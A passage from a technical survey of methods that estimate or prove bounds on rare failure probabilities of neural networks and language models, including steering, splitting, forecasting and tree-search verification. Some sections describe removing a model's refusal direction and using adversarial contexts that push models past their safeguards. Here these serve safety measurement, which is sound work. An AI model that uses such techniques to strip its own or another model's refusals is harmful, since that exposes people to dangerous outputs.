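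GA-AMLS also used far more computation. One estimate for the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 1.33 for QLD, and over 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. At that rate, estimating all 256 targets for one distribution takes as much arithmetic as about 1.9 billion plain runs of the model, nearly half the number used to produce the reference values. Splitting would save much more if only one target mattered, because plain runs measure every target at once.

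The distribution that GA-AMLS fits also treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. On random hexadecimal strings, 11 of 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when they fitted a bell curve, compared with one of 12 when they fitted their usual heavy-tailed distribution. That one estimate was no longer that low when they allowed the activations to be extreme together, but a single target is little evidence.

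### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

A language model can sometimes give a harmful response even to a prompt it usually refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests, but when it always chose the most likely token, its response was harmful for only 1.6%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 17.9% and 0.3%.

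To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model that refuses less often as the proposal. To make this copy, they compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction from the activations as the model runs. Editing activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

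Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also more uneven weights, which make the estimate less stable. To limit the unevenness, Angell and colleagues mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's and switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. If the original makes up half of the mixture, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2. If they also switch after ten tokens, no response can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They choose the settings by testing combinations on a tenth of the requests.

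Angell and colleagues report that the method needs only 5% as many samples, 500 steered responses instead of 10,000 plain ones. But they checked the estimates only against those 10,000 plain responses, which contain on average one harmful response when the probability of harm is 10⁻⁴. They also excluded every request for which plain sampling had found no harmful response. The method's accuracy is therefore untested for the rarest failures, where it would be most useful.

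In one experiment, a second model reworded each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was 5 × 10⁻¹² as originally worded and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings do produce harmful responses. The 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is unconfirmed, and could be far too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original model would give.

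Liu and colleagues instead apply splitting to responses, which doesn't require altering the model. Their method pauses many partly written responses and groups them by their estimated chance of ending in the rare event, based on the model's internal activations. It then gives each group about the same number of copies. If a promising group has a total probability of 0.01 and receives 50 copies, each copy carries a weight of 0.0002. The copies diverge without artificial changes because the model continues each one at random.

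The difficulty is choosing the score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score for a partial response is the probability that the event will eventually occur. Before the first token, that probability is the quantity to be estimated.

### Forecasts from smaller tests

A developer also needs to know how a model might respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

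The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent is multiplied by two-thirds when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

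They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

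The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful response would have taken too many samples. Angell and colleagues estimated this broader probability with steering, and used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger set also appeared, in different words, in the smaller one.

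### What a guarantee would require

All these methods can estimate probabilities far below those that a threshold test can certify, but none comes with a guarantee for the number of samples actually used. The theory behind Webb and colleagues' splitting assumes perfect sampling at every level. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased for any number of samples, but they derive its error distribution only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Parulekar and Liu state that GA-AMLS does not certify safety. Even a positive estimate does not prove that a failure exists, because the activations GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any text.

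Under the zero-failure rule, if N plain samples contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/N. If the samples come from a proposal instead, the limit becomes 3W/N, where W is the largest weight that any failing input or response can have. The proposal therefore gives a lower limit than plain sampling only if W is below 1, which means it must make every possible failure more likely, including those not yet found. Nobody has shown this for a steered language model, which could produce one kind of harmful response more often and another kind less often.

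## Bounding a failure probability by dividing the input space

A proof about a whole region of the input space can rule out failures that sampling might miss. If a verifier proves that every input in one part of the space is good and every input in another part is bad, then p is guaranteed to be at least the probability of the bad part and at most one minus the probability of the good part. Boetius and colleagues used this idea and techniques from yes/no verification to build a tool called PV (for "probabilistic verification").

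### Bounds on a whole box of inputs

A box is a region in which each input has a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation carries these limits through the network one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. To get the lower limit, it does the reverse. For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), it applies the activation to both limits.

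Take a network that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1:

- x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, and so is its ReLU.
- x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is between 0 and 1.
- The output is therefore between 0 and 3.

The true maximum is 2, so the bound of 3 is valid but loose. The first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0, but interval propagation does not account for their shared inputs.

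CROWN, the method PV uses for this step, keeps some of that information by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Since z = x₁ − x₂, the output is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5.

Splitting the box also helps. If we cut it at x₂ = 0.5, interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2.5 on each half. Branch and bound does this repeatedly. In yes/no verification, it discards a box if the bounds prove that the rule holds throughout it, reports a violation if they prove that the whole box breaks the rule, and otherwise splits the box and checks each part.

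### Adding up the boxes

PV keeps going after it finds a violation, because it needs the total probability. It starts with a lower bound of 0, an upper bound of 1 and one box that covers the whole input space. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability, and bound the network's output on each.
2. If every input in a box has the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
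3. If no input in a box has the property, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the property is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.6. The inputs with this property form a right triangle with two sides of length 0.4, so p = 0.4²/2 = 0.08. On a square with side h and lower-left corner (a, b), the sum ranges from a + b to a + b + 2h. The whole square has the property if a + b ≥ 1.6, and none of it does if a + b + 2h < 1.6. Otherwise, the square is undecided. To keep the example short, we split every undecided square into four.

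| Round | Side | New squares | All have it | None have it | Undecided | Bounds on p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 to 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.047 to 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 28 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 0.059 to 0.109 |

In round 1, the sum is at most 1.5 in three of the four squares. That leaves only the square whose lower-left corner is at (0.5, 0.5), which has an area of 0.25 and where the sum runs from 1 to 2. Round 2 splits this square into four and eliminates the part nearest the origin, where the sum is again at most 1.5. The other three parts have an area of 0.0625 each, so the upper bound is 0.1875.

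Round 3 splits those three into twelve squares of area 0.015625. The three nearest to (1, 1) have sums of at least 1.625, so the lower bound rises to 3 × 0.015625 = 0.047. Two squares have sums of at most 1.5 and drop out. The seven undecided squares add 0.109, which puts the upper bound at 0.156.

### Soundness and completeness

The bounds are sound, meaning that p always lies between them. The boxes do not overlap, and those counted in the lower bound contain only inputs with the property, so their total probability cannot exceed p. The boxes subtracted from the upper bound contain only inputs without the property, so their total probability cannot exceed 1 − p. Both bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time. The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that PV does not account for floating-point rounding, so a bound it prints could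 be slightly off.

Completeness means that the method eventually answers any question it can be asked, such as whether p is at most 0.12. (In the example, round 4 settles this.) Boetius and colleagues prove it under the following conditions:

- The limits on the output converge as a box shrinks to a point.
- Repeated splitting eventually shortens every side of a box.
- Every undecided box with a positive probability eventually gets its turn.
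- Inputs exactly on the boundary between good and bad have a total probability of zero.
- The quantity in question does not exactly equal the threshold.

In the example, the last condition rules out asking whether p is at least 0.08. The lower bound approaches 0.08 but never reaches it, so the method would run forever.

Convergence is less obvious for CROWN than for interval propagation, because shrinking a box can make CROWN's limits looser. If the input to a ReLU unit is between −3 and 2, CROWN's lower limit on the unit's output is 0. If the input is between −1 and 2, CROWN uses a different line to bound the output from below, and the lower limit falls to −1. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits still converge.

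The completeness proof does not cover PV's default rule for choosing which input to split. The rule quickly estimates how much each possible split would help and picks the best, so it might skip one input forever. Splitting the longest side every so often restores the guarantee at about the same speed, but the main experiments used the default rule.

PV also needs a formula for the probability of a box. For independent inputs, this is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its side of the box. PV can also handle correlated Gaussian inputs if they are written as a linear function of independent ones and that function is added to the network as an extra layer. For an input with no upper limit, PV cuts at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has negligible probability.

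### Counting violations in real-valued networks

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues gave the name #DNN-Verification to the problem of counting the inputs for which a network violates a given property, without first binarizing the network. Binarizing generally changes which inputs violate the property. They count inputs on a grid that can be as fine as the computer's number format allows.

The exact algorithm uses a yes/no verifier to check whether each box contains any input that violates the property and whether it contains any that complies. If the box lacks either kind of input, it is decided. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box and repeats both checks on each half. Any complete verifier works, but the problem is #P-complete, and the number of calls grows too quickly for the algorithm to handle even moderately large networks.

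They therefore also propose a randomised version, CountingProVe. If every halving divided the violations evenly, one could follow a single branch through s halvings, count the violations in the last box and multiply by 2ˢ. An even division isn't guaranteed, so CountingProVe chooses its cuts to balance the violations on average, and repeats the procedure to get bounds that hold with a chosen confidence. Each of ApproxMC's parity constraints likewise halves the number of solutions on average.

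Boetius and colleagues compared PV with two later tools from Marzari's group: ProVe_SLR, which computes the exact share of violations, and ε-ProVe, which gives an upper limit on that share with 99.9% confidence. They ran the tools on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units.

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
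| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N₄,₃ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | at most 3.61% (65 s) |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | at most 0.73% (20 s) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | at most 4.52% (57 s) |

PV ran on a four-core processor from 2013, while the ProVe_SLR times come from a much faster machine. But PV usually compares less well with ε-ProVe than it does on these three networks. It found a tighter upper limit than ε-ProVe in less time on only 13 of the 36 networks to which the property applies.

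Computing guaranteed bounds also takes much longer than plain sampling. An hour of computation narrows the range for N₄,₃ to 0.63 percentage points. Sampling about 15,000 random inputs would take under a second on a network of this size and give a 99.9% confidence interval of the same width, so the extra hour only removes the 0.1% chance of error.

### Checking a fairness ratio

Some properties compare several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires that

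P(yes, given disadvantaged) / P(yes, given advantaged) ≥ γ

where "yes" is a favourable decision, such as a job offer, and γ is often 0.8. PV rewrites the ratio using four probabilities that it can bound separately:

- p₁ = P(yes and disadvantaged)
- p₂ = P(disadvantaged)
- p₃ = P(yes and advantaged)
- p₄ = P(advantaged)

The ratio is then p₁p₄/(p₂p₃). Its lower limit uses the lower bounds on p₁ and p₄ and the upper bounds on p₂ and p₃, and its upper limit does the opposite.

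Suppose that 40% of people are disadvantaged, that p₁ is between 0.10 and 0.14, and that p₃ is between 0.20 and 0.26. The ratio is at least 0.10 × 0.6/(0.4 × 0.26) = 0.58 and at most 0.14 × 0.6/(0.4 × 0.20) = 1.05, so it could be above or below 0.8. If more splitting narrows p₁ to between 0.115 and 0.118 and p₃ to between 0.225 and 0.235, the ratio is between 0.73 and 0.79. The network is then unfair by this definition, and PV can stop without knowing any of the probabilities exactly.

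FairSquare, a 2017 tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, also divides the input space into boxes, but it refines them with a logic solver, which is much slower than bound propagation. Boetius and colleagues ran PV and FairSquare on 18 fairness problems about predicted income. FairSquare failed to solve four of them within 15 minutes, while PV solved each of those four in 4 to 56 seconds. On the other 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare. The networks have only two or three inputs and at most two hidden units.

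PV found the network fair in all 18 problems. However, the input distributions included impossible values, such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, PV proved the network unfair in three problems and could not decide a fourth within 15 minutes.

### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

PV's largest reported speed-up is over SpaceScanner, a 2020 tool that divides the input space into regions with slanted sides. On 125 robustness problems for one ACAS Xu network, PV took 21 seconds on average and 209 at most. SpaceScanner's developers reported an average of 33 minutes on better hardware. The comparison is approximate because SpaceScanner's code is not public and the two teams used different reference inputs. Only two of the network's five inputs vary in these problems, which makes them easier than problems where all five vary.

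In the unit-square example, each round roughly halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided squares. The number doubles because the undecided squares lie along a line. With n inputs, the boundary between good and bad has n − 1 dimensions, so halving the gap takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes. The factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and 2⁷⁸³ for an image of 784 pixels. It is this large only when every input affects where the boundary lies, because inputs that make no difference to the decision do not need to be split.

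Boetius and colleagues tested PV's limits on networks that predict income from census data, with one to eight input variables. PV checked demographic parity in under 30 minutes for up to seven variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. The eight variables have 2.4 billion possible combinations. Simply trying every combination was faster than PV for up to three variables and slower after that. (A better-optimised program might still win at eight, since running 2.4 billion inputs through ten hidden units takes only a few hundred billion operations.)

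Network size mattered much less. With four variables, PV's running time hardly changed between networks of 10 and 10,000 hidden units. The larger networks were no more accurate, though, so their boundaries may have been just as simple. A large network with a more complex boundary could be harder to verify.

### Placing the cuts near the boundary

Halving a box often puts the cut in an unhelpful place, so Li and colleagues use samples to choose a better one. Their method draws random inputs from an undecided box and favours those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree, which is a series of cuts on single input variables, chosen so that the network's output varies little within each part. The parts become the new boxes, and CROWN tries to prove each one safe or unsafe. Sampling affects only where the cuts go, so the bounds are still certain.

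On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after one to six minutes. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took longer. Basic branch and bound did not finish any of the nine within two hours.

That last result is weak evidence about PV, because Li and colleagues tested a version of branch and bound that always halves the longest side. With its default rule, PV reached a gap of 2.4 points on one of the same networks in a minute, while the regression-tree method reached 6.8 points in four minutes. The two papers used different input distributions and describe the violation differently, so these figures do not show which method is better.

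Li and colleagues also tested the method on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. The gaps between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and the widest leaves the failure probability almost unknown. The method stops once no undecided box has a probability above 0.001, so a gap of 65 points means at least 650 boxes were still undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

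### Splitting on units

A ReLU network is non-linear only because its units switch on and off. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits on the units instead of the inputs. It picks a unit that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the upper and lower bounds on p are equal.

In the network from the start of this section, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so only the second unit can switch. The output is 2x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Splitting the input space once, along x₁ = x₂, makes the network exactly linear on each side. The number of splits needed depends on how many units can switch, which can be small even if the network has thousands of inputs. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of units.

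The drawback is that the regions are no longer boxes. In this example they are triangles, and in a real network they have many slanted sides, which makes their probabilities hard to compute. Boetius and colleagues say this is why splitting on units is difficult in probabilistic verification.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks when it is given the exact probabilities. In their experiments, however, they estimated the probabilities by sampling, so their published bounds have a small chance of statistical error, usually below 1 in 10,000.

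Each problem was to determine whether a network gives the right answer with a probability of at least 95% when Gaussian noise affects the input. The table shows the share of problems that each method solved within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of two versions. PROVEN is an older method that computes linear bounds once, without splitting.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
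| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digits) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV does best with four or five inputs, and BaB-prob does far better with 30 or more. The CIFAR-100 networks have the most inputs in these tests, but splitting on units added little there because PROVEN solved 49% of the problems without any splitting.

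Estimating probabilities by sampling also removes much of the reason to choose BaB-prob over a threshold test. By the zero-failure rule, 180 noisy inputs with no failures show that p is at most 5%, with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of error. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage if it could compute its regions' probabilities exactly.

### When the input distribution is uncertain

All these methods assume a known input distribution, including how the inputs depend on one another. In the unit-square example, p is 0.08 only because x₁ and x₂ are independent. If x₂ always equals 1 − x₁, each input is still uniform, but the sum is always 1 and p is 0. p reaches its maximum of 0.4 if x₂ = 1.6 − x₁ whenever x₁ is at least 0.6, and x₂ = 0.6 − x₁ otherwise. If we know each input's distribution but not how the inputs are related, we can therefore conclude only that p is between 0 and 0.4.

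*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) shows how to bound the failure probability p when the input distribution is only partly known. An interval belief structure describes one input by a list of intervals, each with a range of possible probabilities. For example, a sensor reading might be between 0 and 10 with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. An imprecise copula sets lower and upper limits on how strongly the inputs depend on one another. The method carries both descriptions through the network layer by layer, and the final bounds on p hold for every input distribution that fits both descriptions.

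Each weighted sum creates a new interval for every combination of the old ones, so five inputs with ten intervals each give 100,000 intervals for a single unit in the first layer. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. As of June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues had not implemented the method and expected to need ways of merging intervals to make it practical.

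## Bounding the probability of a bad response from a language model

Dividing the input space into regions works badly for text, because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens with nothing between them. A verifier could instead use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model. But a region around one sentence's embedding may also contain sentences that mean something else, and nobody can convert the region back into text to check. *NLP Verification* (2024) gives the example of a network that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A proof might show that the network classifies a whole region as that question, even though the region also contains an unrelated sentence.

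The earlier methods are also hard to apply to text generation because they bound a single run of a network. A language model runs once for every token it writes, and each randomly chosen token becomes part of the input to the next run.

Fixing the prompt removes both difficulties. The only randomness left is in the choice of tokens, and one run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the exact probability of every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the violation probability p is the sum of these products over all bad responses. The remaining problem is that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens.

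BEAVER (Wadhwa et al., first published in December 2025 and since revised) computes guaranteed bounds on p from a tiny fraction of these sequences. It uses branch and bound, but divides the set of responses instead of the set of inputs.

### The tree of partial responses

BEAVER builds a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token at each branch. Every leaf of the tree belongs to one of three classes:

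- good: a complete response that the oracle accepts
- bad: a complete response that the oracle rejects
- unresolved: a response that is unfinished or that the oracle has not yet checked

The probability of an unfinished leaf is the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, so the leaves' probabilities always add up to 1. The probability of a good response is therefore at least the total probability of the good leaves and at most 1 minus the total probability of the bad ones.

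Suppose a complete good response has a probability of 0.70, a complete bad one 0.10, and an unfinished one 0.20. The probability of a good response is then between 0.70 and 0.90. If the unfinished response continues into a good one 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, this adds 0.18 to the good total and 0.02 to the bad total. Both bounds on the probability of a good response are now 0.88, so the probability p of a bad response is exactly 0.12.

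At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle classifies it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs a forward pass and replaces the leaf with one new leaf for each possible next token. BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance t, or when it runs out of forward passes. The bounds are valid at every step.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. The oracle rejects any response that contains certain risky commands, such as `rm`, which deletes files. With t = 0.08, BEAVER classifies four responses:

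| Forward passes so far | Response | Probability | Verdict | Bounds on a good response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.30 | good | 0.30 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls` | 0.18 | good | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | good | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | bad | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The remaining gap of 0.33 comes from eight unresolved leaves, none with a probability above 0.06. BEAVER can do better by also checking unfinished responses. Once a response contains `rm`, it is bad however it ends, so BEAVER doesn't need to explore its continuations. Applying this check to `rm` and `chmod`, another forbidden command, saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

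With a real vocabulary, BEAVER also has to discard unlikely tokens and some unlikely partial responses. It counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid. An earlier tool, from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), built a similar tree from only the most likely tokens but didn't account for the discarded probability, so its results are exact only for generation restricted to those tokens. Even if the tool reports a probability of zero for biased text, the model could still produce such text through a less likely token. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) fixed this by adding the discarded probability to the upper bound.

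### In what sense the order is optimal

Any order of expansion gives valid bounds, but some orders need more forward passes than others. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable leaf first reaches any tolerance t in the fewest possible passes, among methods that start from an empty tree and expand one partial response per pass.

The proof uses the fact that a partial response is at least as probable as anything that continues it. If a method never expands some partial response with a probability above t, then that response or a shorter beginning of it remains an unresolved leaf. That leaf's probability is also above t, so the method has not reached the tolerance. To reach it, every method must expand all partial responses with a probability above t, and BEAVER expands only those. The toy example has eight, including the empty response, so BEAVER needs eight passes.

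BEAVER does not always give the narrowest bounds. The tolerance limits the probability of the largest unresolved leaf, but the gap between the bounds is the total probability of all unresolved leaves. Suppose two unresolved leaves have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and there is time for one more pass. The first could continue in thousands of ways, while the second always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the first, which leaves the gap at 0.50, although expanding the second would have cut it to 0.30.

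Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER's rule with two others on two models. Choosing leaves at random, in proportion to their probability, took 1.4 times as many passes as BEAVER's rule on a coding task and 2.2 to 2.4 times as many on a toxicity task. A rule that favours branches where violations have already been found also took more passes. For one model on the coding task, it used 30% more but proved 73 prompts safe instead of 54.

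### Results on five models

The evaluation covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks:

- Privacy: the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- Secure code: the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line labelled insecure, and its code must not match any of a set of rules for insecure code. Responses have at most 32 tokens.
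- Toxicity: the model continues a sentence, and a classifier must not score any beginning of the response as toxic. Responses have at most 32 tokens.

Each task has 300 prompts. Each prompt combines a request with an adversarial context, which is text meant to make the model drop its safeguards. A prompt is "risky" if BEAVER proves that p is above 10%, "safe" if it proves that p is at most 10%, and undecided otherwise. The limit was 500 forward passes per prompt for the privacy task (t = 0.01) and 2,500 for the other tasks (t = 0.001).

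The baseline is a sampling verifier that draws complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct good and bad ones. Its bounds also hold with certainty. The table gives totals over the five models, so each row covers 1,500 verdicts.

| Task | Method | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Passes per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | BEAVER | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Privacy | Sampling | 769 | 635 | 96 | 250 |
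| Secure code | BEAVER | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Secure code | Sampling | 485 | 126 | 889 | about 1,700 |
| Toxicity | BEAVER | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |
| Toxicity | Sampling | about 130 | about 200 | 1,172 | about 2,370 |

BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on secure code and about the same number on privacy. It left 21% of prompts undecided on toxicity, 46% on secure code and 6% on privacy. The advantage is largest on toxicity probably because BEAVER can reject a response at its first toxic word, along with every possible continuation. The sampler has to finish the response and can then subtract only the probability of that exact wording.

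The sampling verifier is a weak baseline, however, because it ignores how often its samples are bad. An ordinary threshold test uses that information. On toxicity prompts, three of the five models gave toxic responses with an average probability of at least 61%. If p were 10% or less, the chance of getting at least seven toxic responses in a sample of ten would be below 1 in 100,000. Sampling ten responses takes at most 320 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER's average of 538. On these prompts, BEAVER's benefit is that it removes a very small chance of error. Its advantage is clearer on privacy, where its 19 passes take little more computation than sampling one response of maximum length.

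BEAVER's verdicts can also be used to bound the fraction of risky prompts in a larger set. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a much larger set, counted the risky ones and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval. For privacy, the lowest count for any model was 145, so with 95% confidence at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for each model. The corresponding lower bound is 27% for secure code. For toxicity, it ranges from 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

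These intervals give a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts but not a valid upper bound, because undecided prompts count as not risky. On secure code, Llama-3.3-70B had 155 risky prompts and 120 undecided ones, so as many as 275 of the 300 could be risky.

### Bounding harm from below only

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. They first find a direction in the model's activations that is associated with harm, much as Angell and colleagues did for refusal. The search then favours partial responses that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. The sum of the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds is a guaranteed lower bound on p. If the direction is misleading, the bound is looser but still correct.

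With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method often gave a positive bound where ordinary sampling found no harmful response. Most of these bounds were tiny and depended strongly on the temperature. For one request to Phi-4, the bound rose from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at a temperature of 0.4 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 1.0. These bounds give little information about the actual risk, but the search also returns the harmful responses, which a developer can use in further training.

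When harmful responses are common, plain sampling is far more informative than a bound that holds with certainty. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0, 8.6% of sampled responses were harmful, which gives a lower limit of 2.4% on the probability of harm with 95% confidence. The lower bound that holds with certainty was 4 × 10⁻⁹, nearly six million times lower.

A lower bound on the probability of a bad response can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the lower bound is 10⁻⁹, the true probability could be 10⁻⁹ or 0.9. BEAVER also adds up the probabilities of good responses, which gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad one.

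Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of the one-sided method with BEAVER on two models, using 50 prompts per task. On secure code, the one-sided method proved 12 prompts risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. On toxicity, the one-sided method proved 6 and 20, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. The one-sided method also used 1.1 to 1.8 times as many forward passes as BEAVER. However, they counted a prompt as risky only if its violation probability was above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the one-sided method for much rarer harm.

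### Long responses

The amount of computation BEAVER needs depends on how many partial responses have a probability above t, and a response's probability falls as it gets longer. Suppose the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9. The most likely 32-token response then has a probability of 0.034, but the most likely 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. With t = 0.001, BEAVER would stop 66 tokens into even the most likely response. It could still prove a response bad if the violation appears early, but it could never prove a 500-token response good.

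Lowering t helps only slowly. The table shows what happened with one four-billion-parameter model on the secure-code task:

| Tolerance t | Average gap between bounds | Undecided prompts (of 300) | Passes per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 176 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 143 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 99 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold reduction in t took about five times as many passes and cut the gap by about 38%. If that pattern continued, reaching an average gap of 0.01 would take roughly 80 million passes per prompt, for responses of only 32 tokens.

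Refusals are hard to certify for the same reason. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on the final answers of two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On toxicity prompts, 301 of one model's chains of reasoning included a decision to refuse, but BEAVER proved the answer safe after only one of them. The model could word its refusal in very many ways, each with a probability below t.

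A model's uncertainty has a similar effect even when responses are short. Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans manufacturing steps. After training on 70% of the data, it had an average probability between 0.974 and 1 of producing a complete, well-formed plan. With 1% of the data, the bounds were 0.128 and 0.991.

### What the oracle counts as bad

The bounds are guaranteed only for the oracle's verdicts. The privacy oracle, for example, rejects any address on its list. A model could guess some of these addresses from a company's naming pattern, so a violation does not prove that the model memorised the address. Several of Nazeri and colleagues' oracles are lists of forbidden words, so they reject a refusal that mentions a listed word and accept a harmful answer that contains none.

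In an earlier toxicity experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the classifier score at which text counts as toxic. Raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

Replacing the oracle can make a larger difference. Spieker and colleagues also tested a model that writes text descriptions of molecules, using 90 prompts. In the part of the tree they explored, complete descriptions had an average probability of 0.248, compared with 0.084 for those that also passed a chemistry checker.

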